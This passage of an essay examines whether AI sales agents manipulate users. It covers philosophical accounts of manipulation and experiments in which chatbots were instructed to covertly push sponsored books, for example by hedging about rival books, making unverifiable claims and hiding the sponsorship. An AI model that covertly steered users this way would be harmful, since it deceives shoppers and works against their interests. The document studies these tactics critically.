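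Other accounts define manipulation by its relation to reason. One such account says that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers things like subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics. If "bypassing reason" covers every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. Some philosophers therefore ask how the influence relates to the reasons people have. The encyclopedia entry quotes Moti Gorin, who describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts the target's rationality. It also quotes Massimo Renzo, who says the manipulator works against people by using their own ability to respond to reasons.

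On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, points out that people who would never steal from or assault their friends often manipulate them. According to the encyclopedia entry, Noggle's early version of the account sets ideals for mental states: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause.

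Nagging is better described as pressure than as trickery. On the pressure account, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. For example, a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug may take it anyway because refusing would upset the doctor. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. More recently, Noggle has tried to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both work through mistakes, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against their better judgment.

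Klenk's own account defines manipulation as "careless influence", which has two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. A salesperson who knows that a buyer has excellent reasons to choose a car still meets both conditions if they use flattery because it works, without caring whether it tells the buyer anything about the car.

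Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use:

- **Incentives:** the system's training rewards it for changing what people do, believe or want.
- **Intent:** the system reliably acts on those incentives, as if it were planning.
- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off.

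They think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and doesn't agree has been coerced.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying which feature of an influence people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This approach is useful for assessing sales agents, because people object to several different things about them.

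### The argument against sales agents

The case for saying that sales agents manipulate their users runs as follows:

1. The agent serves a goal set by its operator, which can diverge from the user's.
2. It picks its words for their effect on that goal.
3. The user doesn't know this, or can't see it at work.
4. Influence of this kind is manipulation.

If all four premises are true, the agent manipulates its user. The first three describe the agent and its user, so one can check them case by case. Whether premise 4 is true depends on what manipulation is.

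The hidden-influence account supports premise 4 only on one reading of premise 3. A user who doesn't know that the agent is selling is like the smokers who didn't know about the alcohol industry's payments, but one who knows it is selling and can't tell which sentences it chose for their effect is more like a smoker looking at an ordinary warning.

On the indifference account, premise 2 is enough without premise 3, because an agent that chooses its words only for their effect on sales disregards whether they show the user any reason to buy. But an agent can still aim for a sale without being careless in Klenk's sense if the operator limits it to statements that help people judge the product. Gorin's idea of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons leads to much the same result.

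The remaining accounts don't support premise 4 as it stands. An agent could satisfy the first three premises with a polite, accurate sales pitch that applies no pressure. The user would read and think about the pitch, so it wouldn't literally bypass their reason. It might still trick them if they mistook it for impartial advice, but that isn't one of the premises.

The first three premises correspond roughly to incentives, intent and covertness in Carroll and colleagues' list. No premise corresponds to harm, so anyone who thinks manipulation has to be harmful would need to add one.

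### Premise 1: the product may suit the user

Someone who wants a light travel camera and buys a good one seems to have no complaint, whatever the seller's motives. In cases like this, the operator's and the user's goals align.

Under Premise 1, the seller's goal and the customer's interests can diverge but don't have to. In Hiraoka and colleagues' study, the salespeople had instructions to sell camera A whatever the customer preferred. When the camera suited a customer, that was partly luck, because the salesperson would have given the same pitch to someone it didn't suit.

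Susser and colleagues add that people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe the damage to people's autonomy (their ability to make their own decisions) as deeper than the financial damage.

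The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation takes this ability away. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. People can also care far more about choosing a career for themselves than about choosing a phone charger. So if the product suits the user, the manipulation is much less harmful and perhaps much less wrong. But a suitable product doesn't show that the agent wasn't manipulating the user, except on accounts that include the target's interests in the definition. On Barnhill's account, for example, manipulation typically works against the person's self-interest.

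### Premise 2: a program has no intentions

Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. One objection to applying this to dialogue agents is that a program doesn't intend anything; it produces the words that its training and instructions make likely.

Premise 2 doesn't require the program to have a mind, however. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for behaviour that can be understood as planning towards an objective, and they explicitly make no claims about consciousness or moral status. They describe a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better alternative by its own model of the world and its own measure of success. Zeng and colleagues' charity agent comes close to meeting this test whenever it takes the highest-scoring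 move. The test is harder to apply to a language model given a paragraph of sales instructions, because nobody can simply look up the model's measure of success.

This idea of intent also excludes accidents. An agent in training tries some moves at random, so if it guilt-trips a user by chance, it doesn't yet intend to. If it comes to guilt-trip users regularly because doing so raises donations, the guilt-tripping counts as intentional.

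The objection is stronger against the requirement that someone intended to hide the influence. Salvi and colleagues did intend this, since they gave instructions to conceal the persuasion. But an agent that a company trained on sales records could learn that people buy more when it is vague about its purpose, without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing an intention to the system based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. The encyclopedia entry describes a weaker requirement from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it. A company that rewards sales and never checks how the agent makes them fits that description well. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* drops the requirement of intention and treats the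 algorithm itself as the manipulator. *Rethinking Manipulation* relies on function instead, so an influence is not accidental if its function is to affect people in that way.

One can also hold that only people manipulate. On that view, the agent did not manipulate its user, but the company has no better excuse for what the agent did. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for their systems even when the systems behave unexpectedly.

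### Premise 3: users expect selling

The objection to premise 3 is that nothing is hidden, because anyone who opens a shop's chat window expects it to sell things. This is largely right for an agent like Javo. Susser and colleagues' remarks about cigarette warnings support the objection, since shoppers can guess why a shop has a sales assistant and roughly what it will do.

It works less well for SalesAgent, whose users thought they were talking about books. It also matters what people expect. Shoppers may know that the shop wants to sell them something without knowing that it wants to sell them a particular novel, or that the agent has estimated how anxious they are and is choosing its arguments to match. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is there at all, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance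 makes an influence covert. Before researchers can measure how many shoppers notice a sales pitch, they have to decide which of these things a shopper would need to notice.

People's expectations also depend on who they think is advising them. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café with an old friend, an AI that listens patiently and reassured her when she lost her job. If the AI mentioned a nice restaurant, she would probably hear it as a friend's suggestion, even if she knew that companies pay for advertising.

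*Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026) reviews research in which people found news chatbots more trustworthy and persuasive than equivalent articles, and were more likely to adopt biased or malicious stories from them. This research doesn't show how much people trust a shop's chatbot, but it suggests that knowing generally how the business works may not protect people very well once they are in a conversation.

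According to the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. Customers know that sales staff want a sale, so staff who try to make one don't violate those terms. A companion chatbot or general assistant that starts selling changes the terms, possibly without the user knowing.

### Premise 4: human salespeople do the same

Human salespeople also serve someone else's goal, choose their words for effect and don't mention their commission. Either this isn't manipulation, in which case premise 4 is false, or it is, and sales dialogue agents are no worse than human salespeople.

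Some human salespeople do manipulate their customers. Klenk's car salesperson is an example, and his lines are dishonest even though they are common in car showrooms. The objection is more convincing for ordinary friendliness, such as remembering a customer's name. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts a good deal of everyday tact as manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. Klenk also means his definition to be morally neutral. Anyone who defends premise 4 with such a broad definition can't conclude from that alone that sales agents wrong their users.

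Another reply is that machines differ from people in relevant ways. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than those ordinarily applied to people. One reason is scale. A pushy salesperson affects the customers in one shop, whereas an operator who adds a pushy sentence to a system prompt affects every conversation at once. Tannenbaum's trial alone included millions of visitors.

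Sales agents and human salespeople also differ in how they can tailor their persuasion. Good salespeople adapt to their customers using what they can see and remember. Susser and colleagues worry that software can use records of someone's behaviour, and of millions of other people's, to find weaknesses the person doesn't know about. The evidence on sales agents doesn't yet support this worry. The charity research found only weak matches between personality and tactic, and Zeng and colleagues' agent could barely predict whether people would agree to donate.

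Neither scale nor tailoring by itself turns persuasion into manipulation. An honest advertisement doesn't become manipulative when a million people read it, and an agent doesn't manipulate someone with a bad back by recommending a lighter camera. Susser and colleagues argue that targeting makes a hidden influence more worrying but isn't necessary for manipulation. Scale and tailoring are good reasons to hold sales agents to a higher standard than a shop assistant, but they don't help to prove premise 4.

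### Three test cases

Three imaginary agents show where the accounts disagree.

Two agents are each asked for a novel about the sea, and both reply that *Moby-Dick* follows a whaling voyage and that many readers love it. A publisher pays the first agent for each copy the agent sells, and its developers built it to say whatever sells. Its user assumes it is impartial. The second agent earns nothing from its recommendations, and its developers built it to tell people only what will help them choose.

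**The open guilt appeal.** A label at the top of the chat identifies the agent as an automated fundraiser that will appeal to the user's emotions. The user says that money is tight. The agent, which uses whatever tactics raise donations, replies that a child will go to bed hungry because of the user, who then gives $2.

A household robot tries to get its owner to rest more. From nine o'clock it gradually dims the lights and makes its conversation duller. It says nothing false. The owner never asked for this and doesn't notice, but goes to bed earlier and feels better.

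| Is it manipulation? | Paid bookseller | Open guilt appeal | Sleep robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery | Arguably, if it relies on seeming impartial | Yes, if the guilt is out of proportion | Probably not |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unpaid bookseller isn't manipulative under any of the five accounts, although it said exactly what the paid one said. This seriously limits studies in which people or language models rate an agent's replies, because on some accounts the manipulation isn't in the replies. To find it, an investigator would have to look at how the operator set up the agent and what the user had reason to believe.

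On the hidden-influence account, the payment matters because it is secret, and the paid bookseller could fix the problem by disclosing it. On the indifference account, the payment is only evidence of manipulation, which depends on how the agent came to choose its words. A paid agent whose developers limited it to informative descriptions would not be manipulative, but an unpaid agent that said anything to keep people chatting would be.

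The guilt appeal is hard for Susser and colleagues to call manipulation, because the user knew what the agent was doing. On their account, the appeal either coerced the user or moved them with a bad reason. It doesn't seem to be coercion, since the user could have closed the window. Susser and colleagues might well still criticise the agent for offering a bad reason. They say that one of Uber's methods for keeping its drivers working may be ethically questionable without being manipulation. But many people would call a guilt trip manipulation even if it was labelled. The trickery and pressure accounts explain why, since the user isn't to blame for the child's hunger and the agent made it unpleasant to refuse.

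Some versions of the trickery account are hard to apply to machines in this case. On Noggle's early version, manipulators try to induce a state that they regard as faulty. If the agent has no view about how guilty the user ought to feel, it can't meet that condition. Other philosophers ask whether the guilt really is excessive, which can be answered whether a person or a machine produced it.

The case also bears on whether labels can prevent manipulation. Telling users about an agent's influence ends the manipulation if manipulation is always hidden influence, but an honestly labeled agent can still manipulate people if manipulation can also consist of pressure or misplaced guilt.

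Susser and colleagues give an example similar to the sleep robot. You plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that your friends manipulated you, even though you made a better decision by your own standards. This is also manipulation on Klenk's account, but for a different reason. People who steer someone for that person's own good often care whether the person has reasons to act, but not whether their method reveals those reasons. Dimming a lamp, for example, doesn't show someone why sleep is good for them.

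The indifference account is the only one that classifies all three agents as manipulative, which may be a strength or a sign that it is too broad. It also applies to parents who distract a small child from a tantrum, and Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible. So even if the robot manipulates its owner, it may not be doing anything wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes a common view that manipulation usually counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, a few good nights' sleep might justify the manipulation if the robot had no better way to bring them about.

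The agent could have done better by asking its owner once, in the daytime, whether they would like the lights to dim at nine. Carroll and colleagues note that people can consent to being influenced, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. An owner who said yes might still not notice the lights dimming on a particular evening, but they would have agreed to it.

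## How far a chatbot can steer a purchase

Philosophers disagree about which of these agents manipulate people, but researchers can measure whether an agent changes what people buy without settling that question. Steering is a measurable shift in users' choices towards the option the operator prefers:

steering = share who choose that option when the agent promotes it − share who would choose it anyway

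The second share is hard to measure in an ordinary shop. Shops often promote products that are already popular, so strong sales of a promoted camera may only mean it is a good camera. An experiment avoids this problem if the researchers pick the promoted product at random or promote different products to different people.

An operator can steer shoppers in two main ways. Placement is the choice of what the shopper sees first, as when a search engine puts paid results at the top of the page. Persuasion is what the agent says about the products. A list of search results steers mostly through placement, while a chatbot can also argue for a product, answer objections and talk the shopper out of the alternatives.

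### Two novels by the same author

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, tested whether a chatbot could influence which of two books people chose. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The system prompt instructed the model to favour the first novel for some participants and the second for the others, stressing the favoured book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying. Afterwards, participants said which book they would want to buy.

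Switching which book the assistant promoted changed the share of people who chose each book by about 36 percentage points. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of people switching, but it is the difference between two opposite sales pitches, and no group talked to a neutral assistant. They assume that a neutral result would fall in the middle, which would mean each pitch moved about 18% of people. The experiment can't confirm this because one book may have been easier to sell than the other.

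In one conversation, a user said they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant had instructions to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy, but suggested that trying a new genre could be exciting. When the user agreed, the assistant praised their "adventurous spirit". It later warned that the unresolved mysteries in *Kafka on the Shore* could be frustrating. Its claims about the two plots may all have been true, but it used the user's willingness to try a new genre as a reason to ignore their taste.

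About 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of them correctly named the book it was promoting. Even so, its pitch had a significant effect on them. The other 39% didn't notice, although the instructions had told everyone that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants could also earn £2 for answering the questions about influence correctly. Ordinary shoppers get neither the explanation nor the bonus, so they might well notice less often.

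### A bookshop with 5,495 titles

Salvi and colleagues gave people a much wider choice of books, and participants expected to receive the one they chose. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week. Each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40.

In the chat versions, the shopper described what they wanted, the model searched the catalogue, and the five closest matches appeared in a swipeable row. Software picked one of the five at random to be sponsored. In the search version, each page showed ten books, with the two sponsored ones first. Sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the shopper's taste, so without steering, shoppers would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. This 20% is the second share in the definition of steering.

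The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first, with every book's usual catalogue description.
- **Chat with persuasion:** a chatbot that wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored books strongly and never reveal that they were sponsored.
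- **Labelled persuasion:** the same hard sell, but with a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- **Covert persuasion:** a chatbot told to push the sponsored books so subtly that shoppers wouldn't notice.

After choosing, shoppers were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system favoured. The researchers' detection score is the average share of these picks that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

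| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Out of 1,000 shoppers using the search page, about 224 would choose a sponsored book, 24 more than expected by chance. Out of 1,000 using the persuasive chatbot, 612 would choose a sponsored book and about 223 would report noticing any bias, so at least 389 would choose a sponsored book without reporting bias. With the covert chatbot, 407 would choose a sponsored book and 146 would report bias.

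About 11% of shoppers reported bias even when the system promoted books only through placement, and on the search page, those who did were little better than chance at identifying the promoted books. Most shoppers in the persuasive chat didn't notice the sales pitch, but those who reported bias identified the promoted books about 80% of the time.

### Placement against persuasion

Most of the steering came from the instruction to sell. Between the two placement versions, replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 12.7. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share by a further 34.4 points, with a margin of error from 25.4 to 43.3.

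The persuasive models also wrote new descriptions, while the placement version used the catalogue descriptions, so the two versions differed in more than the sales goal. This probably explains little of the gap, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. Lively descriptions written without a sales goal should have helped the other books about as much as the sponsored ones.

The experiment shows only that position has little effect within a short list. The shoppers had just five books to swipe through at a time and had to choose one, so a book in fifth place still had a good chance of being seen. A shop that sells thousands of headphones, by contrast, can put a product on a page that almost nobody opens.

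When told to persuade, GPT-5.2 sold sponsored books to 47.6% of its shoppers and Claude Opus 4.5 to 67.9%, with Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 in between. The differences between models were not significant, but each model served only about 80 shoppers in each version, so this is weak evidence that they persuade equally well.

Records of what people do after talking to ordinary assistants show a similar effect. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later web browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, the share who searched for it by name rose by 4.3 percentage points in the week after an assistant recommended it, compared with 1.8 points after a passing mention. The order in which the assistant named the brands made no reliable difference.

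This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who get a recommendation have often asked for one and may already be more eager to buy than people who see a brand mentioned in passing. Both researchers also work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement. But the pattern fits the idea that the words around a product matter more than its place in the answer.

### Talking down the alternatives

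To find out how the models sold the books, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less so. Three language models labelled the descriptions in all 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots, and a tactic counted as present only if all three agreed. The researchers compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of the other books in the same conversation.

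| Tactic in the persuasive chat | How much more often, and for which books |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | 96 points more for sponsored books |
| Linking the book to the shopper's stated tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books |
| Uncheckable claims about a book's good reception | 43 points more for sponsored books |
| Citing popularity as a reason to read it | 33 points more for sponsored books |
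| Hedging, with caveats and warnings | 55 points more for other books |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 points more for other books |

The researchers' coding guide gives "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow" as an example of hedging. A flat description might say only that a book is a collection of horror stories. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

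These tactics leave the shopper with a lopsided comparison, even if each description is fair on its own. If the chatbot gives an accurate and useful warning that one novel is slow but doesn't mention that the sponsored novel is just as slow, the shopper will get the wrong idea of which book suits them. They can notice the omission only if they already know the sponsored book. The camera-selling agent, by contrast, praised a rival camera before making the case for its own and had no tactic for criticising the rival.

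Outright fabrication was rare. Models made claims that the catalogue contradicted, such as an inflated rating, only about 3 points more often for sponsored books than for others. But this definition excludes claims that the catalogue neither confirms nor contradicts, such as a statement that critics consider a book a must-read. These count as embellishments, even though the model may have made them up, and they were common. The low figure for fabrication therefore does not show that nearly everything the models said was true.

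### What predicted a sale

The researchers next asked which tactics went with the choice of a sponsored book. For each conversation, they calculated how unevenly the model had used each tactic, and fitted an equation that amounts to

chance of choosing a sponsored book = starting value + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Here Δ₁ to Δ₁₁ measure how much the model's use of each of the eleven tactics favoured the sponsored books. Each is 0 if the model treated all the books alike, and 1 if it gave the sponsored books the full advantage of that tactic. For hedging, 1 means the model hedged about every non-sponsored book and never about a sponsored one. The β values estimate how much each tactic adds to the chance of a sale. The starting value also depends on which model the shopper talked to and which version of the shop they used.

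Hedging had the largest statistically significant estimate, at 20.9 points. Flat descriptions of the other books came next at 18.9, followed by links to the shopper's tastes at 11.8. Praise had no significant association with sales.

Praise may still have helped sell the sponsored books. The models praised nearly all of them in glowing terms, so there were few conversations without praise for comparison. Hedging predicted success better than praise did in the equation, but we can't tell from this whether a chatbot that never praised the sponsored book would have sold as many.

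The models, like the charity persuaders, chose their tactics as they went along, so the estimates for hedging and flat descriptions don't prove causation either. Suppose a shopper asks for a novel about a lighthouse and only the sponsored book matches. A model might truthfully warn that the other four aren't about lighthouses, but the shopper would have chosen the sponsored one anyway. The hedging would then coincide with a sale it didn't cause. Such cases probably occurred, since the researchers told the models that the catalogue might return unrelated books for unusual requests.

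The tactics are also hard to separate. When the researchers added measures of style, such as the length of the descriptions and how confident they sounded, the estimate for hedging fell to 14.2 points and no tactic was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The covert version partly tests whether neglecting the alternatives helped to sell sponsored books, because the researchers told its models to keep all descriptions similar in length. Sponsored descriptions were 29 words longer than the others, down from 67, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Sales of sponsored books also fell, which is consistent with that explanation. But these models also hedged less about other books and made fewer links to the shopper's tastes, which may have contributed to the drop.

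### Labels and concealment

The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference wasn't significant, with a margin of error running from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels may have had no effect or may have prevented a useful part of the steering, but they clearly didn't prevent most of it, because people still chose labelled books at well over twice the rate expected by chance.

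The labels barely changed the sales pitch. The models still praised the sponsored books and hedged about the others, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label shows shoppers which book someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot has also promoted it by giving the other four books short, discouraging descriptions.

Only 39.9% of shoppers in this version reported any bias, surprisingly few given that the shop had told them about the promotion. This may be partly because the question asked about "bias", and shoppers who had read a clear notice about sponsored books may not have considered the recommendations biased. The figure could therefore understate how many people saw and understood the labels.

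Comparing the labelled and covert versions from February is cleaner than comparing either with January's unlabelled persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned shoppers to the two February versions over the same few days. The labelled chatbot sold sponsored books to 55.5% of shoppers and the covert one to 40.7%, so hiding the sales pitch lost the operator more sales than disclosing it. To avoid notice, the covert models had to tone down the tactics that made the open pitch one-sided.

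That gives an operator some reason to be open, at least over a single sale, though one that worries about its reputation might reason differently. Only 14.6% of shoppers who used the covert chatbot reported bias, which was not significantly more than with placement alone.

The rate of sponsored choices was 40.7% with the covert version, about 1.8 times the search page's rate and 1.5 times the placement chatbot's. The paper reports that the covert version doubled the rate compared with the placement versions, but 40.7% is double only the 20% expected by chance.

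On the hidden-influence account, the labelled chatbot is much less likely to be manipulative than the covert one, yet it steered more people. So on that account, how strongly a chatbot steers people is a poor guide to whether it manipulates them.

### A book or a dollar

Because shoppers might have clicked on a book just to please a pushy chatbot, the researchers checked how much they valued their choices by offering each of them a dollar instead of the book. The share who kept the book was 33.1% with search, 30.3% with the placement chatbot, 37.6% with the persuasive one, 38.8% with labels and 38.2% with concealment. None of the differences between versions was significant.

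Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced shoppers, who would otherwise have given up the promoted books more readily. The persuasive chatbots do seem unlikely to have left people with books they wanted much less, but the test is a weak measure of conviction. Nearly two-thirds of shoppers gave up a book worth about $7 for $1, and in a pilot almost everyone accepted $2. People who care so little about any of the books have little to lose by following the chatbot's suggestion.

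The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. In each of the three persuasive versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell by 3.2 points with the placement chatbot and by 1.2 with search, a change that could be due to chance. Among shoppers who used the first persuasive chatbot, 26 gave up their book for the dollar and 5 did the reverse.

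About 38% had kept their books to begin with, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. They may have decided that the book wasn't right for them, or resented being tricked. The fall was just as large among shoppers who had seen the warning and the labels, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that wasn't on the labels, or took more notice when the researchers spelled it out.

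### How far the result travels

The experiment covered one cheap kind of product, books, in a single session of about 11 minutes. The shoppers weren't spending their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. Someone buying a laptop would probably read reviews elsewhere and think for longer. Repeated conversations could lead people to trust the chatbot more or to recognize when it is steering them.

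Choosing the sponsored books at random made the effect of persuasion easier to measure, but it was unrealistic as a way of selling. A real advertiser would try to show thrillers to people who like thrillers, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that this could make persuasion stronger. Such targeting could also make some of the persuasion harmless, since people would more often end up with a book they wanted.

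The researchers also couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid people the price of their book instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone had chosen believing they would get a book, and the substitution couldn't have affected the results. But it means nobody followed up on whether people read or liked the books.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), the nearest thing to a replication, found that a chatbot could move people towards whichever of two virtual index funds it promoted, even the worse one. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to books, where one choice is often about as good as another.

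Outside experiments, people don't have to choose a product. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed assistant users to 20 large online shops. Among users who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, about 2 in 100 answers that named a specific product led to a visit to that product's page within a day. The rate for the same people and shops in earlier weeks was about 2 in 10,000.

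The effect was large in relative terms, but 98 of every 100 answers led to no such visit. The 61.2% in the book experiment can't be applied to everyone who asks a chatbot what to buy, because it is a share of people who had to pick a book.

The assistants' influence is clearer among people who went on to look at products. On days when they opened a product page at the shop the assistant had named, 44% saw a product from the answer they had received. To check that these weren't just popular products, Iannelli and Ai matched each answer with a similar one given to someone else, and only 1.5% saw a product from the matched answer. Some people may have had the product in mind before they asked, and the study counted visits, not purchases. Nobody had set the assistants to favour particular products for the study, so it measures an influence that an operator could exploit rather than steering itself.

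Some general assistants already use language that would suit a seller. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to real shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a first-person preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so the results don't suggest that the assistants were consistently promoting a sponsor's product. But an assistant that already tells people what it would buy could start selling for a sponsor by changing only which product it names.

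An assistant can also favour some products without being instructed to. *The price of advice*, by Zac and Gal, reports an experiment on how chatbots affect spending. They write in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, that chatbots directed shoppers to established brands that cost more but were not clearly better. If no operator chose those brands, this isn't steering as defined here, but the shopper still pays the higher price.

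### Steering with a question

A shopping agent can influence a choice before it uses placement or persuasion, through the questions it asks about what the shopper wants. Suppose a camera shop's agent asks whether picture quality matters and never mentions zoom. The customer will probably say yes, and the agent can then recommend the camera with the best pictures as the one that meets the customer's needs. The agent has said nothing false, and its ranking may be fair given the customer's answers.

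*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested whether an assistant's questions could steer a purchase, using simulated shoppers in 40 cases. After neutral questions, the program that made the final choice picked the sponsored product in 16 cases. When the assistant asked a question designed to favour the sponsor, it picked that product in 28. In 12 cases the shopper ended up with a worse product, and in none with a better one. All the choices stayed within the shopper's budget, so a price check would not have caught the problem.

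Telling the assistant about the sponsor's interest without giving it a targeted question changed none of the choices. The test used only 40 simulated cases, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on real shoppers. A real shopper can say "I also care about zoom" without being asked, whereas a simulated one may only answer the question.

If the method works on people, it would be hard to detect with the means researchers have used so far. Salvi and colleagues were able to compare descriptions of sponsored books with descriptions of other books in the same conversation. A one-sided question doesn't allow such a comparison, because the bias comes from a question the agent left out.

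Iannelli and Ai propose measuring steering in ordinary use by having an assistant name one of several suitable products at random and counting the visits that follow. With order records from the shops, researchers could also count purchases. Tannenbaum's trial on live websites measured revenue, but it compared shops with and without a sales agent, so it can't show how many customers bought a different product because of what the agent said.

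## Whether telling users protects them

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most of the steering persisted despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label. Whether telling users the truth protects them depends on what the operator discloses and what users do with the information. Disclosure is still the obvious remedy, and it should be a complete one if manipulation is always hidden influence.

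### Machine, seller, sales pitch

An operator can tell users that the agent is a machine, that it is selling something, or which of its sentences are the sales pitch. Users can know one without knowing the others. SalesAgent's users could have known they were talking to a program and still thought the conversation was about science fiction. Javo's visitors know that it is a machine and that it works for a shop, but they don't know which remarks it chose for their effect on sales.

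Disclosures that an agent is selling also vary in how much they tell users. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of software tools that supply ads to AI agents, lists five elements of a disclosure, of which the word "Sponsored" alone provides only the first: a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, an explanation of why this ad was selected, the commercial relationship, and a separation between ads and ordinary results.

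### Why a label might work

The theory behind disclosure comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn what persuaders want, what tactics they use and how to cope with them. When people recognise a persuasion attempt, they use this knowledge to judge the product and the seller. A shopper who recognises "only a few left" as a sales tactic can decide not to hurry.

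Under the model, people can recognise a pitch without resisting it, because they have their own goals. Someone who needs a camera, for example, may listen to a salesperson for the facts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as knowledge of both common marketing tactics and what marketers hope to achieve with them. People can learn the goal from a "Sponsored" label, but they still have to spot the tactics themselves.

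Some experiments suggest that a warning can help protect users. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who focus on possible gains with warier people who focus on avoiding losses. The two groups judged brands alike when an intent to manipulate was very obvious or not apparent at all. When researchers made the gain-focused people suspicious beforehand, that group reacted much like the warier one. A warning may therefore help most when the intent to manipulate is unclear and the user would otherwise trust the pitch.

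For a label to change a decision, four things have to happen:

1. The user sees it.
2. The user understands and believes it.
3. The user connects it with the argument the agent is making.
4. The user acts on it, for instance by giving the argument less weight or looking elsewhere.

The chance that all four happen is

P(seen) × P(understood, if seen) × P(connected, if understood) × P(acted on, if connected)

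If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, the label would work for 24% of users. A label can therefore fail for most users even if each step usually succeeds.

### Telling people that Jessie is a bot

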